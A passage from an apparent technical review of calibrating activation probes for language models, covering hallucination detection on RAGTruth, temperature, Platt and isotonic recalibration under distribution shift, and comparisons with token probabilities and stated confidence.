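Rathmayr and colleagues avoid the problem of changing activations by always probing the same model, which they call an observer. The observer reads the source documents, the question and another model's finished response, but generates nothing. The probe estimates the probability that the response contains unsupported content. The method needs only the other model's text, so it also works for models whose activations are not public.

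They fitted a logistic probe for each of four observers on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported passages. Each probe used a middle layer's activations, averaged over the response and reduced to 512 components. Without this reduction, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.80 on test data. Stronger regularization worked about as well.

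On 2,700 test responses, the four probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 and ECEs of 0.073 to 0.088. The table shows results by author for the largest observer, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Model that wrote the response | Responses with unsupported content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 38.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.2% | 0.84 |
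| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.89 |
| All six together | 34.9% | 0.89 |

The six separate AUROCs average 0.86. The pooled AUROC is higher because a probe can also raise it by detecting which authors make more errors.

The class weights may explain much of the ECE. Rathmayr and colleagues used balanced weights, which suit a base rate of 50%, but the base rate in the test set was 34.9%. Under the normal model used earlier, this mismatch alone would produce an average error of about 0.08. For GPT-4's responses, correcting for the base rate would lower a score of 0.50 to 0.09.

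At a cutoff of 0.5, F1 was 0.76 on all responses but 0.40 on those from each of the two GPT models. Some of this drop would occur even if the probe's error rates stayed the same. For example, a probe that catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 16% of good ones has an F1 of 0.76 when 35% of responses are bad. When 10% are bad, its F1 is 0.49, because a larger share of the responses it flags are good. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore warn that a different base rate requires a new cutoff.

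All six author models appeared in the training data, so Rathmayr and colleagues also refitted the probes with one author left out at a time. Across the four observer models, this changed the average AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. But RAGTruth gives the same source documents to all six authors, so the training data still included the documents used for the test responses. Removing those documents as well changed AUROC by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual authors. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar author lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. However, all six authors date from 2023, and these controls did not measure calibration.

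Changing the dataset had a larger effect. On HaluEval, another collection of supported and unsupported responses, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues do not report calibration error for HaluEval, but say the default cutoff was even less suitable there. They did not test their probes on a different observer and expect the probes would not transfer, because different observers' activation spaces are not aligned.

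## Recalibration with temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Recalibration leaves the language model and the probe unchanged and passes the probe's logit z through a function fitted to labelled examples. This function has far fewer parameters than a probe with thousands of weights, so fitting it takes far fewer labels. Its only input is z, which limits the errors it can correct.

### The three functions

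Temperature scaling computes σ(z / T), where T is a positive number. Platt scaling computes σ(a·z + b), with a slope a and an intercept b. If b is fixed at zero, Platt scaling is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Some papers call Platt scaling a one-parameter method, which is true only in that case. We fit both methods by minimizing log loss on labelled items that were not used to train the probe.

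Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher logit never means a lower probability. The usual algorithm sorts the items by logit and starts with each item's label as its corrected value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm groups the items with those values and gives each the group's average label. It repeats this until the values never decrease. Suppose six items, sorted by logit, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second, third and fourth items form a group with an average of 0.33, so the corrected values are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1.

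Isotonic regression chooses the number of steps from the data, so it can fit almost any rising curve, but it can also fit noise. In the example, two true items are enough to give every later item in their range a score of exactly 1, so a single false item there would make the log loss infinite. The flat steps also create ties, so isotonic regression can change AUROC, unlike temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive slope.

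### Matching the correction to the fault

Temperature scaling suits logits that are all too large or too small by the same factor. For example, a temperature of 4 reduces a logit of 6 to 1.5, which lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.82. When scores are too close to 0.5, as they are for most of Koyun's pathology probes, the fitted temperature is below 1.

Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, because dividing a logit by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign. If we add 3 to every logit in the earlier example of fifty statements in five equal groups, the temperature with the lowest log loss is about 6.5, which moves the scores closer to 0.5 but leaves each on the same side.

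| Share true | Score with the offset | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.170 |

Temperature scaling reduces ECE from 0.40 to 0.22 by pulling every score towards 0.5. However, all fifty statements still score above 0.5, and the highest-scoring group is now underconfident. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −3 removes all of the calibration error.

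Platt scaling needs a negative slope to correct a reversed ranking. Some implementations don't allow one, including Afrin and Shihab's, which requires the slope a to be at least zero. On fully reversed scores, the best permitted slope is zero, which gives every item the base rate as its score. Isotonic regression also gives every item the base rate in this case, unless we set it to fit a decreasing curve.

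| Fault | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits too large or too small by one factor | Repairs it | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| All logits too high or too low by one amount | No | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Error that varies along the scale | No | Partly | Repairs it |
| Reversed ranking | No | Only with a negative slope | Only with a falling curve |
| Lost ranking | No | No | No |

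If true and false items now have similar logits, recalibration can only bring the scores close to the base rate. Better ranking requires a new probe or more information about each item.

### Why a correction fitted on source data can fail

A correction fitted on source data transfers to target data only if each logit corresponds to the same share of positive labels in both datasets. Suppose a probe's logits are 1 too low on held-out data from its training source, so Platt scaling adds 1. If the logits are 3 too high on the target data, the correction makes them 4 too high.

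Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled target data alone cannot guarantee correct calibration after a shift. In their argument, all target items look identical, and either 25% or 75% of them are positive. Any method without target labels must give the same score in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Recalibrating with unlabelled data therefore always requires an assumption about how the data changed.

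Temperatures fitted to language models' own output probabilities have the same problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that each dataset needs its own temperature, partly because a single number may be too restrictive. They add a separate temperature and constant for each answer option, which for a probe with one logit amounts to Platt scaling. Their full method also retrains the language model, which would change the activations a probe reads.

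### What each kind of data assumes

| Data used for the correction | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Labelled source items | Each logit corresponds to the same share of positives in source and target |
| A few labelled target items | They are a random sample of the target data, with accurate labels |
| Unlabelled target activations, for re-centring | All logits moved by the same amount, and the base rate did not change |
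| Unlabelled target inputs, for importance weighting | The probability of the label given the input did not change, and the source data cover the target data |
| Labelled items from several other domains | The target's error resembles the average error in those domains |

Re-centring, described earlier for new subjects, subtracts the average target activation and needs few items. In the earlier normal model, the logits have an overall standard deviation of 2.8, so the average logit of 100 unlabelled items has a standard error of about 0.28.

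Matching the spread of the logits in the same way can make calibration worse. If all the logits have doubled, restoring the old spread correctly halves them. But if the true and false classes have moved closer together, the overall spread shrinks from 2.8 to 2.2, and restoring it would multiply the logits by 1.26 when they should be halved.

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, weights each labelled source item by how common such inputs are in the target data relative to the source data. Researchers usually estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With exact weights and the assumptions in the table, minimizing the weighted source loss is the same as minimizing the target loss. The weights are hard to estimate from activations because, when each activation vector has thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred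 items, a classifier can separate almost any two samples, even two from the same dataset, which makes its weights meaningless.

A correction fitted to several domains at once can remove only the error they share. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a different kind of probe, which predicts whether a lot is at stake in a conversation. The probe's scores were too low on most test datasets, and a shared intercept could correct part of that error. If the offsets differ in sign, the pooled intercept falls between the corrections each domain needs. For example, if logits are 3 too high in one domain and 1 too low in another, subtracting 1 from both leaves the first 2 too high and the second 2 too low. The pooled fit would also have a smaller slope, which would make scores less extreme in every domain but leave them offset.

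Target labels avoid these assumptions only if the labels are sound. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) simulates corrections fitted to a probe's estimates instead of labels, using 20 to 2,000 items and three constructed probes with the same mean squared error. When the probe's estimates were consistently offset, adding items moved the correction closer to the wrong value.

### An audit of language model judges

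Afrin and Shihab compared most of these options in September 2026, on 1,176 transfers between domains such as mathematics, summarization and code. Their thirteen judges are language models that state the probability that another model's answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. The scores don't come from probes, but the correction procedures are the same.

Each domain had 40 items. Source corrections used 24 labelled items, target corrections used 16, and the remaining 24 target items formed the test set. The table covers the main 448 transfers, from eight judges with up to 7 billion parameters. Without correction, the average Brier score was 0.414 and the average ECE was 0.393.

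| Correction | Change in Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, source labels | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt, source labels | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic, source labels | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt with importance weights | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt, then EM base-rate correction | +0.023 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature, labels from all other domains | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
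| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

Sixteen target labels gave the best result, including on answers from a second model and across ten random splits of the data. But the best method only lowered the average Brier score to 0.243, compared with 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5. The uncorrected scores were extremely overconfident. A judge's stated probability of 1 was converted to a logit of 13.8, and temperatures could go up to about 55, which would lower that score to 0.56. Much of the gain may therefore come from moving the scores toward 0.5.

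This would also explain why temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling here. A very high temperature gives scores near 0.5, which keeps the Brier score near 0.25 whatever the target domain's accuracy. In 20% of the source fits, Platt scaling had a slope of almost zero, so it gave nearly every item a score close to the source domain's accuracy. If that accuracy is 5% and the target's is 60%, the Brier score is 0.54. The audit is therefore only weak evidence that probes don't need an intercept.

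Results from stronger judges better support using target labels. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, source-fitted Platt scaling made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt scaling on 16 target labels reduced the average Brier score from 0.299 to about 0.18. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source-fitted scaling raised the average score from 0.232 to about 0.28, while scaling on target labels lowered it to about 0.18. Some of the improvement from target labels may come simply from learning how often answers in the target domain are right.

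Importance weighting changed nothing because the source and target questions had too little in common. In the typical transfer, a classifier using word counts separated them perfectly, so the weights on the source items were almost equal after the largest were capped. The implementation did work in a simulation where the datasets overlapped and only the inputs changed. There, weighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as with exact weights. A representation other than word counts might show more overlap.

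The difference in accuracy between source and target did not reliably predict whether a correction would transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and only 0.09 for the second model's answers. The uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labelled target items predicted the corrected score better.

Recalibration also changes decisions made at a fixed cutoff. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains reduced the share of answers that scored at least 0.5 from 74% to 37%, and made the accept-or-abstain decisions worse on average.

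### Recalibrated probes in a study of human oversight

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues reported figures for two correctness probes before and after Platt scaling. They wanted to decide when to trust a model's answer and when to trust a human's. Both probes used activations from the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B at the last token of the answer. One was linear, and the other was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers.

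| Probe | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | Brier score, raw | Brier score, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

The perceptron had the lower ECE and the linear probe the lower Brier score, before and after scaling. The perceptron's ECE improved far more than its Brier score. An average gap of 0.125 means a squared calibration error of at least 0.016, apart from sampling noise. Removing nearly all of that error should have lowered the Brier score by well over the 0.006 observed. Either some of the remaining error cancels out within the bins, or the correction slightly worsened the ranking.

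These figures pool several datasets, which can hide offsets in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues measured this effect for the stated confidence and answer consistency of models available only through an interface. A correction fitted on pooled data reduced the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within single datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. Part of the within-dataset ECE is sampling noise, because the seven datasets averaged fewer than 300 test questions each. Shi and colleagues did not report this comparison for the probes. But on two datasets, the perceptron's corrected scores were below the human confidence on every question, so a rule that picked the more confident source always chose the human.

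### PING and calibration as part of training

A probe can also be designed for calibration from the start. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (Berkowitz et al., 2025) presents PING, a framework that trains probes on a fixed language model to answer benchmark questions directly, including questions from MedMCQA. The probes are at least as accurate as the model's generated answers and reportedly reduce ECE by up to 96%. The accompanying software, Tatonetti Lab's *Pingkit*, trains multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks whose size depends on the amount of data. These are more flexible than the linear probes in most of the studies above.

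The 96% reduction is the largest across several models and benchmarks, including MMLU, not a typical result or one for MedMCQA alone. It is measured against standard generated answers, so it combines the benefit of using a probe with the benefit of training it for calibration, and doesn't show whether PING would beat an ordinary probe with Platt scaling. The percentage also doesn't give the size of the error, since a fall from 0.50 to 0.02 and a fall from 0.05 to 0.002 are both reductions of 96%. A large reduction on a benchmark doesn't establish that the calibration would survive a change of dataset.

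In a separate test, a model tuned to withhold medical information generated answers with zero accuracy, and PING recovered 87% of its lost MedMCQA performance. This is good evidence that the activations still contained the answers, but the test measured accuracy rather than calibration.

Mishra and colleagues cite this work to support building calibration into a probe's design. Their own evidence supports calibrating after training instead, since they reduced ECE by 60% with Platt scaling.

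### How many target labels are enough?

No published study appears to vary the number of target labels for a truth probe. The closest are the audit, which used 16 labels, and the video study by Ben-Ami and colleagues, in which eight labelled videos were enough to correct a very large offset.

We can estimate the precision of Platt scaling from the fifty-statement example, assuming that the calibration items have the same mix of scores. For n labelled items, the standard error is about 1/√(0.17n) for the offset, measured at the middle of the scores, and about 1/√(0.23n) for the slope. These formulas assume a large sample, so the first row is only a rough guide.

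| Target labels | Standard error of the offset | 95% range for a score that should be 0.50 | Standard error of a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.10 |

Fitting an intercept is worthwhile if the true offset is larger than the standard error of its estimate, which is about 0.6 logits with 16 labels. That many labels are enough to detect an offset of 3 logits and remove most of it, but an offset of 0.3 is better left uncorrected. With around 100 labels, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice, because it can correct errors in both scale and offset, and its second parameter adds little noise.

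Isotonic regression needs more labels. A step based on 20 items with a true share of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.11. Ten steps with a standard error of 0.05 each would require about 1,000 labels. In the medical study, which had roughly 100 calibration statements per style, isotonic regression left a much larger error than Platt scaling.

Checking a correction takes more labels than fitting one. Afrin and Shihab developed a test that rejects a correction only when its target error must exceed a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10 and 1,024 labels each from the source and target, the test rejected only 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded the tolerance. Passing such a test is therefore no evidence of good calibration. They conclude that a small set of target labels is better used to fit a correction than to check one.

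## Probes compared with token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model's output already provides several estimates of the chance that an answer is right, and we can recalibrate them in the same way as a probe's scores. A correctness probe also needs labelled answers and access to activations, so it is worth using only if its scores are more accurate than these estimates, especially under distribution shift.

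### Four rival signals

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compares trained probes with four other kinds of signal. The table gives invented scores for a model that answers "York" when asked where Judi Dench was born.

| Signal | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token probability | The answer's two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, with a geometric mean of 0.60 | Token probabilities |
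| Probability of "yes" | Asked whether the answer is right, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 | Token probabilities and a second query |
| Agreement between samples | 7 of 10 sampled answers are York, which gives 0.70 | Many answers to each question |
| Stated (verbalized) confidence | The model writes "90%", which gives 0.90 | Only the text |

Token probability measures confidence in a particular wording. If the model splits its probability between "York" and "the city of York", each wording gets a lower score even though both name the same place. Measuring agreement between sampled answers avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

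Across eight models, Mahaut and colleagues found that probes ranked true statements above false ones, and questions the model could answer above those it couldn't, more reliably than the other signals did. Stated confidence and agreement were reasonable alternatives for instruction-tuned models. But the probes had the advantage of training on about 54,000 labelled statements or 11,000 labelled questions from the same datasets used for testing. The competing methods in the question task were also weak, since token probability was measured on the question rather than on an answer.

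### What a fair comparison needs

Training on labels sets the scale of a probe's output, but raw token probabilities and stated confidence are not fitted to those labels. A probe may therefore have a lower ECE than raw stated confidence because of the labels rather than the activations. A fair comparison recalibrates token probabilities and stated confidence with the same labels. This problem affects AUROC less, because recalibrating a single score hardly changes its ranking. However, a classifier trained on the labels to combine several output features can improve the ranking.

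A comparison should also use the same answers for every signal. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B stated a usable confidence for only 72% of its answers to one set of questions, while the probe scored all of them.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied why probes often answer questions more accurately than the model's own output probabilities. They fitted linear probes to the last layer of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table shows accuracy for GPT-J, including that of a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 validation examples.

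| Dataset | Output probabilities | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but the output probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to this difference. In many disagreements, the output gave high probability to the wrong answer while the probe's probability was near 50%. The probe then gains accuracy if the answer it slightly favors is right slightly more than half the time. The probe and the output rarely gave high probability to opposite answers except on CREAK, which is evidence against the idea that these models usually "know" the right answer and output another.

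Liu and colleagues also checked the effect of labels by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the same kind of question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's output was 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. The probes' advantage over the original model thus came partly from training. GPT-J's 50.4% accuracy on CREAK could mean that its output contains no information about the claims, or that an offset, which recalibration could correct, makes it favour one answer.

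### Forecasts of news events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) compares probes with stated confidence on questions about news events. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to make forecasts. It usually reads five news articles with each question, reasons about them, and gives a short answer and a probability. The prompt states that a Brier score will determine the model's reward, so stated confidence should be a stronger baseline here than in an ordinary chat model. Still, the model's stated confidence averaged about 50%, while only 37% of its answers were right.

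Sarfati and colleagues trained probes at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning. They combined activations across tokens by mean, attention or covariance pooling. Covariance pooling computes two sets of 64 learned features at every token, multiplies each feature in one set by each in the other, and averages the products over the tokens, so the score depends on which features are active together.

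Attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated, so Sarfati and colleagues chose one at layer 21, read late in the reasoning. They also tested probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. None of the scores in the table is recalibrated.

| Model and questions | Pooling | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
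|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster, same source | Covariance | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster, Sky Sports | Covariance | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster, Al Jazeera | Covariance | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, same source | Mean | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, same source | Attention | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The first row covers 3,020 forecasts on only 302 questions. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, the noise floor is about 0.02 if the forecasts are independent, but it could reach about 0.04 if errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The probe may therefore have almost no real calibration error on this source.

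Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and overconfident above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the probe did, with both AUROCs at about 0.76, so recalibrating it on the training labels would probably have closed most of the gap in the first row. Sarfati and colleagues did not test this.

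The results on new sources are better evidence for the probe, although its ECE more than tripled on Al Jazeera questions. Stated confidence ranked answers to those questions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587, so recalibration could not have made it very informative. Besides covering a different subject, the Sky Sports prompts contained no retrieved articles and averaged about 610 tokens, compared with 2,900 in the original test set.

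On the GLM models, the probes had higher AUROC and lower ECE. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer in the reasoning that the probe takes as input. On the 423 forecasts without such a draft and with a usable stated confidence, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, a similar check left a clear advantage of 0.110. Attention pooling doesn't fully explain the probe's higher ECE on this model, because the best-calibrated probe of any type still had an ECE of 0.097.

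### Unfamiliar mathematics

The same study trained correctness probes on about 4,000 problems from MATH and tested them on 145 harder competition problems, with four answers per problem. It used the original Qwen3-8B and a copy trained with DCPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards calibrated stated confidence. The methods compared with the probes included versions recalibrated with isotonic regression, so this comparison is fairer than the one on forecasts.

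| Measure | Original model | Calibration-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| AUROC, best rival | 0.752 (token probability) | 0.865 (token probability) |
| ECE, probe | 0.083 | 0.143 |
| ECE, best rival | 0.270 (recalibrated token probability) | 0.125 (recalibrated stated confidence) |

For the original model, the probe did clearly better on both measures. Sarfati and colleagues did not ask this model for its confidence, so we can't tell how recalibrated stated confidence would have compared.

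For the calibration-trained model, the probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did but had a higher ECE. The reported 95% interval for the ECE difference is 0.009 to 0.074, in favour of stated confidence. But the central estimate of 0.040 doesn't match the 0.018 difference between the two ECE figures, and 145 problems are few for such a small difference. Because the probe ranked answers better, a few labels from the new problems might be enough to give it the lower ECE too. On new problems from MATH itself, recalibrated stated confidence could also have a lower ECE than the probe.

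### Why stated confidence differs from internal accuracy signals

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar compared the directions in activation space that predict accuracy and stated confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and fitted a linear probe on activations at the end of the question to predict the share of answers that were correct. A second probe predicted the confidence the model states when asked only for a rating. Both probes worked on Qwen2.5-7B, but the cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04 at every layer.

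Asking for an answer and a rating in the same prompt seemed to make the mismatch worse. Miao and Ungar computed one direction as the difference between average activations at high and low stated confidence, and another as the difference between average activations at high and low accuracy. The similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

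Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Nearly perpendicular weights are weak evidence for this, because they can still give correlated scores. The forecasting study found that the probe's score and the stated probability were related in a different model. When its researchers removed a news article or added a misleading one, both moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases.

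As a remedy, Miao and Ungar use the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question. They then add a vector to the activations while the model states its confidence, scaled to move the stated confidence to the target. The table shows ECE on MATH.

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
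| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The steered confidence scores rely on labels both to train the probe and to recalibrate it with isotonic regression, while the unsteered scores use no labels. The comparison therefore shows that a model can be made to state calibrated confidence, but not how much of the benefit comes from the activations and how much from the labels. The vectors also changed stated confidence on other datasets, but Miao and Ungar report calibration only on MATH.

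### Training a model to state the probe's score

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026) fine-tunes a model to state a probe's confidence scores in its text, so that users of the finished model don't need its activations. A reasoning model first answers each trivia question 20 times, and a probe scores every answer. The researchers then replace the confidence stated in the text with the probe's score. For example, when asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, the model answered York with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe's score of 66 replaced the 85. Another language model checks that the wording of the reasoning still fits the new number. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of these texts.

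The next table compares the result with other signals for Qwen3-14B. The last column shows the average across three other sets of factual questions. The original model's accuracy was 26% on those sets and 73% on trivia.

| Source of confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token probability | 0.251 | 0.695 |
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression on trivia labels | 0.013 | 0.274 |
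| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Stated confidence after training on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Stated confidence after training on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 |

On trivia, recalibration made stated confidence as well calibrated as the probe. On the other questions, it removed only half of the calibration error. Recalibration still mapped a stated 90% to the score that fit trivia answers, although accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower. The probe's ECE was low on these questions, so its scores must have fallen with accuracy. On SimpleQA, where only 6.6% of answers were right, the probe's average score was at most about 0.14.

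Training on probe scores carried over much of this benefit, but the model's stated confidence was still less well calibrated than the probe on the unfamiliar questions. Calibration depended on where the training numbers came from. When the researchers trained on the share of the 20 answers that were right, ECE on the other questions was 0.227, even though this share estimates a question's true accuracy more closely than the probe does.

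To find out why, they combined the ranking from one set of labels with the values from the other. Labels with the probe's ranking and the accuracy values gave an ECE of 0.145, while labels with the accuracy ranking and the probe's values gave 0.233. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the probe ranked the training examples. They suggest that a model can learn this ranking because the probe derives it from the model's own activations, whereas the model can learn some of the variation in accuracy only by memorizing individual questions.

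The method also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. After training on four-option MMLU questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.089 and the fine-tuned model 0.058 on ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 0.127 for the original stated confidence.

### What activations add to output features

A classifier could also be trained on labels to combine several output signals without reading any activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (October 2026) built such a baseline from the prompt, the full text, the answer, its length and format, token probabilities, and agreement between samples. They measured how much AUROC rose when they added a hidden-state probe's score.

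In one task, models had to recall the identifiers of computer security techniques and weaknesses, and an error meant giving an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The multiple-choice rows below use the baseline that covers the most text, which includes both the chosen option and the full response.

| Task and model | Output features | Hidden states | Both |
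|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

On the recall task, the hidden states ranked answers well by themselves, but adding them to the baseline raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. On multiple choice, the hidden states added 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama. Llama's gain would have been 0.060 if the baseline had left out the model's written explanation, so a weak baseline can exaggerate the value of a probe. Li and colleagues measured only ranking, so it remains open whether hidden states improve the calibration of a combined score.

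In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) compared their probe with a simpler baseline, the highest probability the model gives to any option in a multiple-choice question. The probe combines this probability with measures of how the activation changes from layer to layer, such as whether successive updates point in the same direction. For each method, they ranked answers by confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident ones, and averaged that rate over every possible number of answers kept. The probe had a lower average than the baseline in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. The largest reductions were over 0.20, although many were below 0.02.

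This measure depends only on ranking, although the paper's title includes the word "calibrated". The probe's raw scores are probably miscalibrated, because Eusebi and colleagues trained it with balanced class weights.

### Better-calibrated rivals

Agreement between sampled answers can be used to calibrate confidence without correctness labels. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample two answers to each calibration question and record a 1 if they agree and a 0 if they don't. Averaging these results over many questions with similar token probabilities gives the typical rate of agreement. If the two answers agree 70% of the time when the token probability is near 0.9, isotonic regression replaces 0.9 with 0.7. After calibration, the model needs to generate only one answer per question.

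They tested this on 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, with 400 calibration questions and 600 test questions in each.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, recalibrated on agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Probe trained and recalibrated on agreement | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
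| Probe trained and recalibrated on correctness | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

The probe trained on correctness had the lowest ECE, close to the noise floor of about 0.04 for evenly spread scores. Agreement with 100 samples ranked answers much better and had the best Brier score. The probe is therefore better when labels are available and repeated sampling takes too much compute, but sampling gives more information about each answer.

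The agreement probe did about as well when it read another model's embeddings of the question and answer as when it read the tested model's own activations. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' earlier result and suggests that such probes partly learn which kinds of question are hard.

Zollo and colleagues also fitted the corrections on one group of languages or one dataset and tested them on another. Average ECE was 0.175 for raw token probability, 0.134 after recalibration on agreement, 0.110 for the agreement probe, and 0.074 for agreement with 100 samples. Fresh sampling has an advantage here because it measures agreement on the new question and needs no scale fitted on other data. Between mathematics datasets, recalibration raised the ECE of token probability from 0.101 to 0.140. These tests did not include a probe trained on correctness.

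Reinforcement learning can also improve stated confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) uses it to train a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first number can depend only on the question, so its training target is the share of sampled answers that are right. The second can also depend on the answer just given, so its target is whether that answer is right.

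On mathematics problems like those used in training, this lowered the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.208 to 0.028. These figures are slightly optimistic because Finlay and colleagues chose among training checkpoints using the same test questions. The improvement partly carried over to factual questions, with an ECE of 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA, where only 5% of answers were right. Reversing the two training targets raised the ECE to 0.128 on TriviaQA and 0.529 on SimpleQA.

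Another training method reached an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter model, but its AUROC was 0.508. The model's confidence was almost the same for every answer and happened to match its average accuracy. Finlay and colleagues' own method had nearly the same ECE and an AUROC of 0.797. They did not compare it with a probe.

### Which signal holds up under which shift

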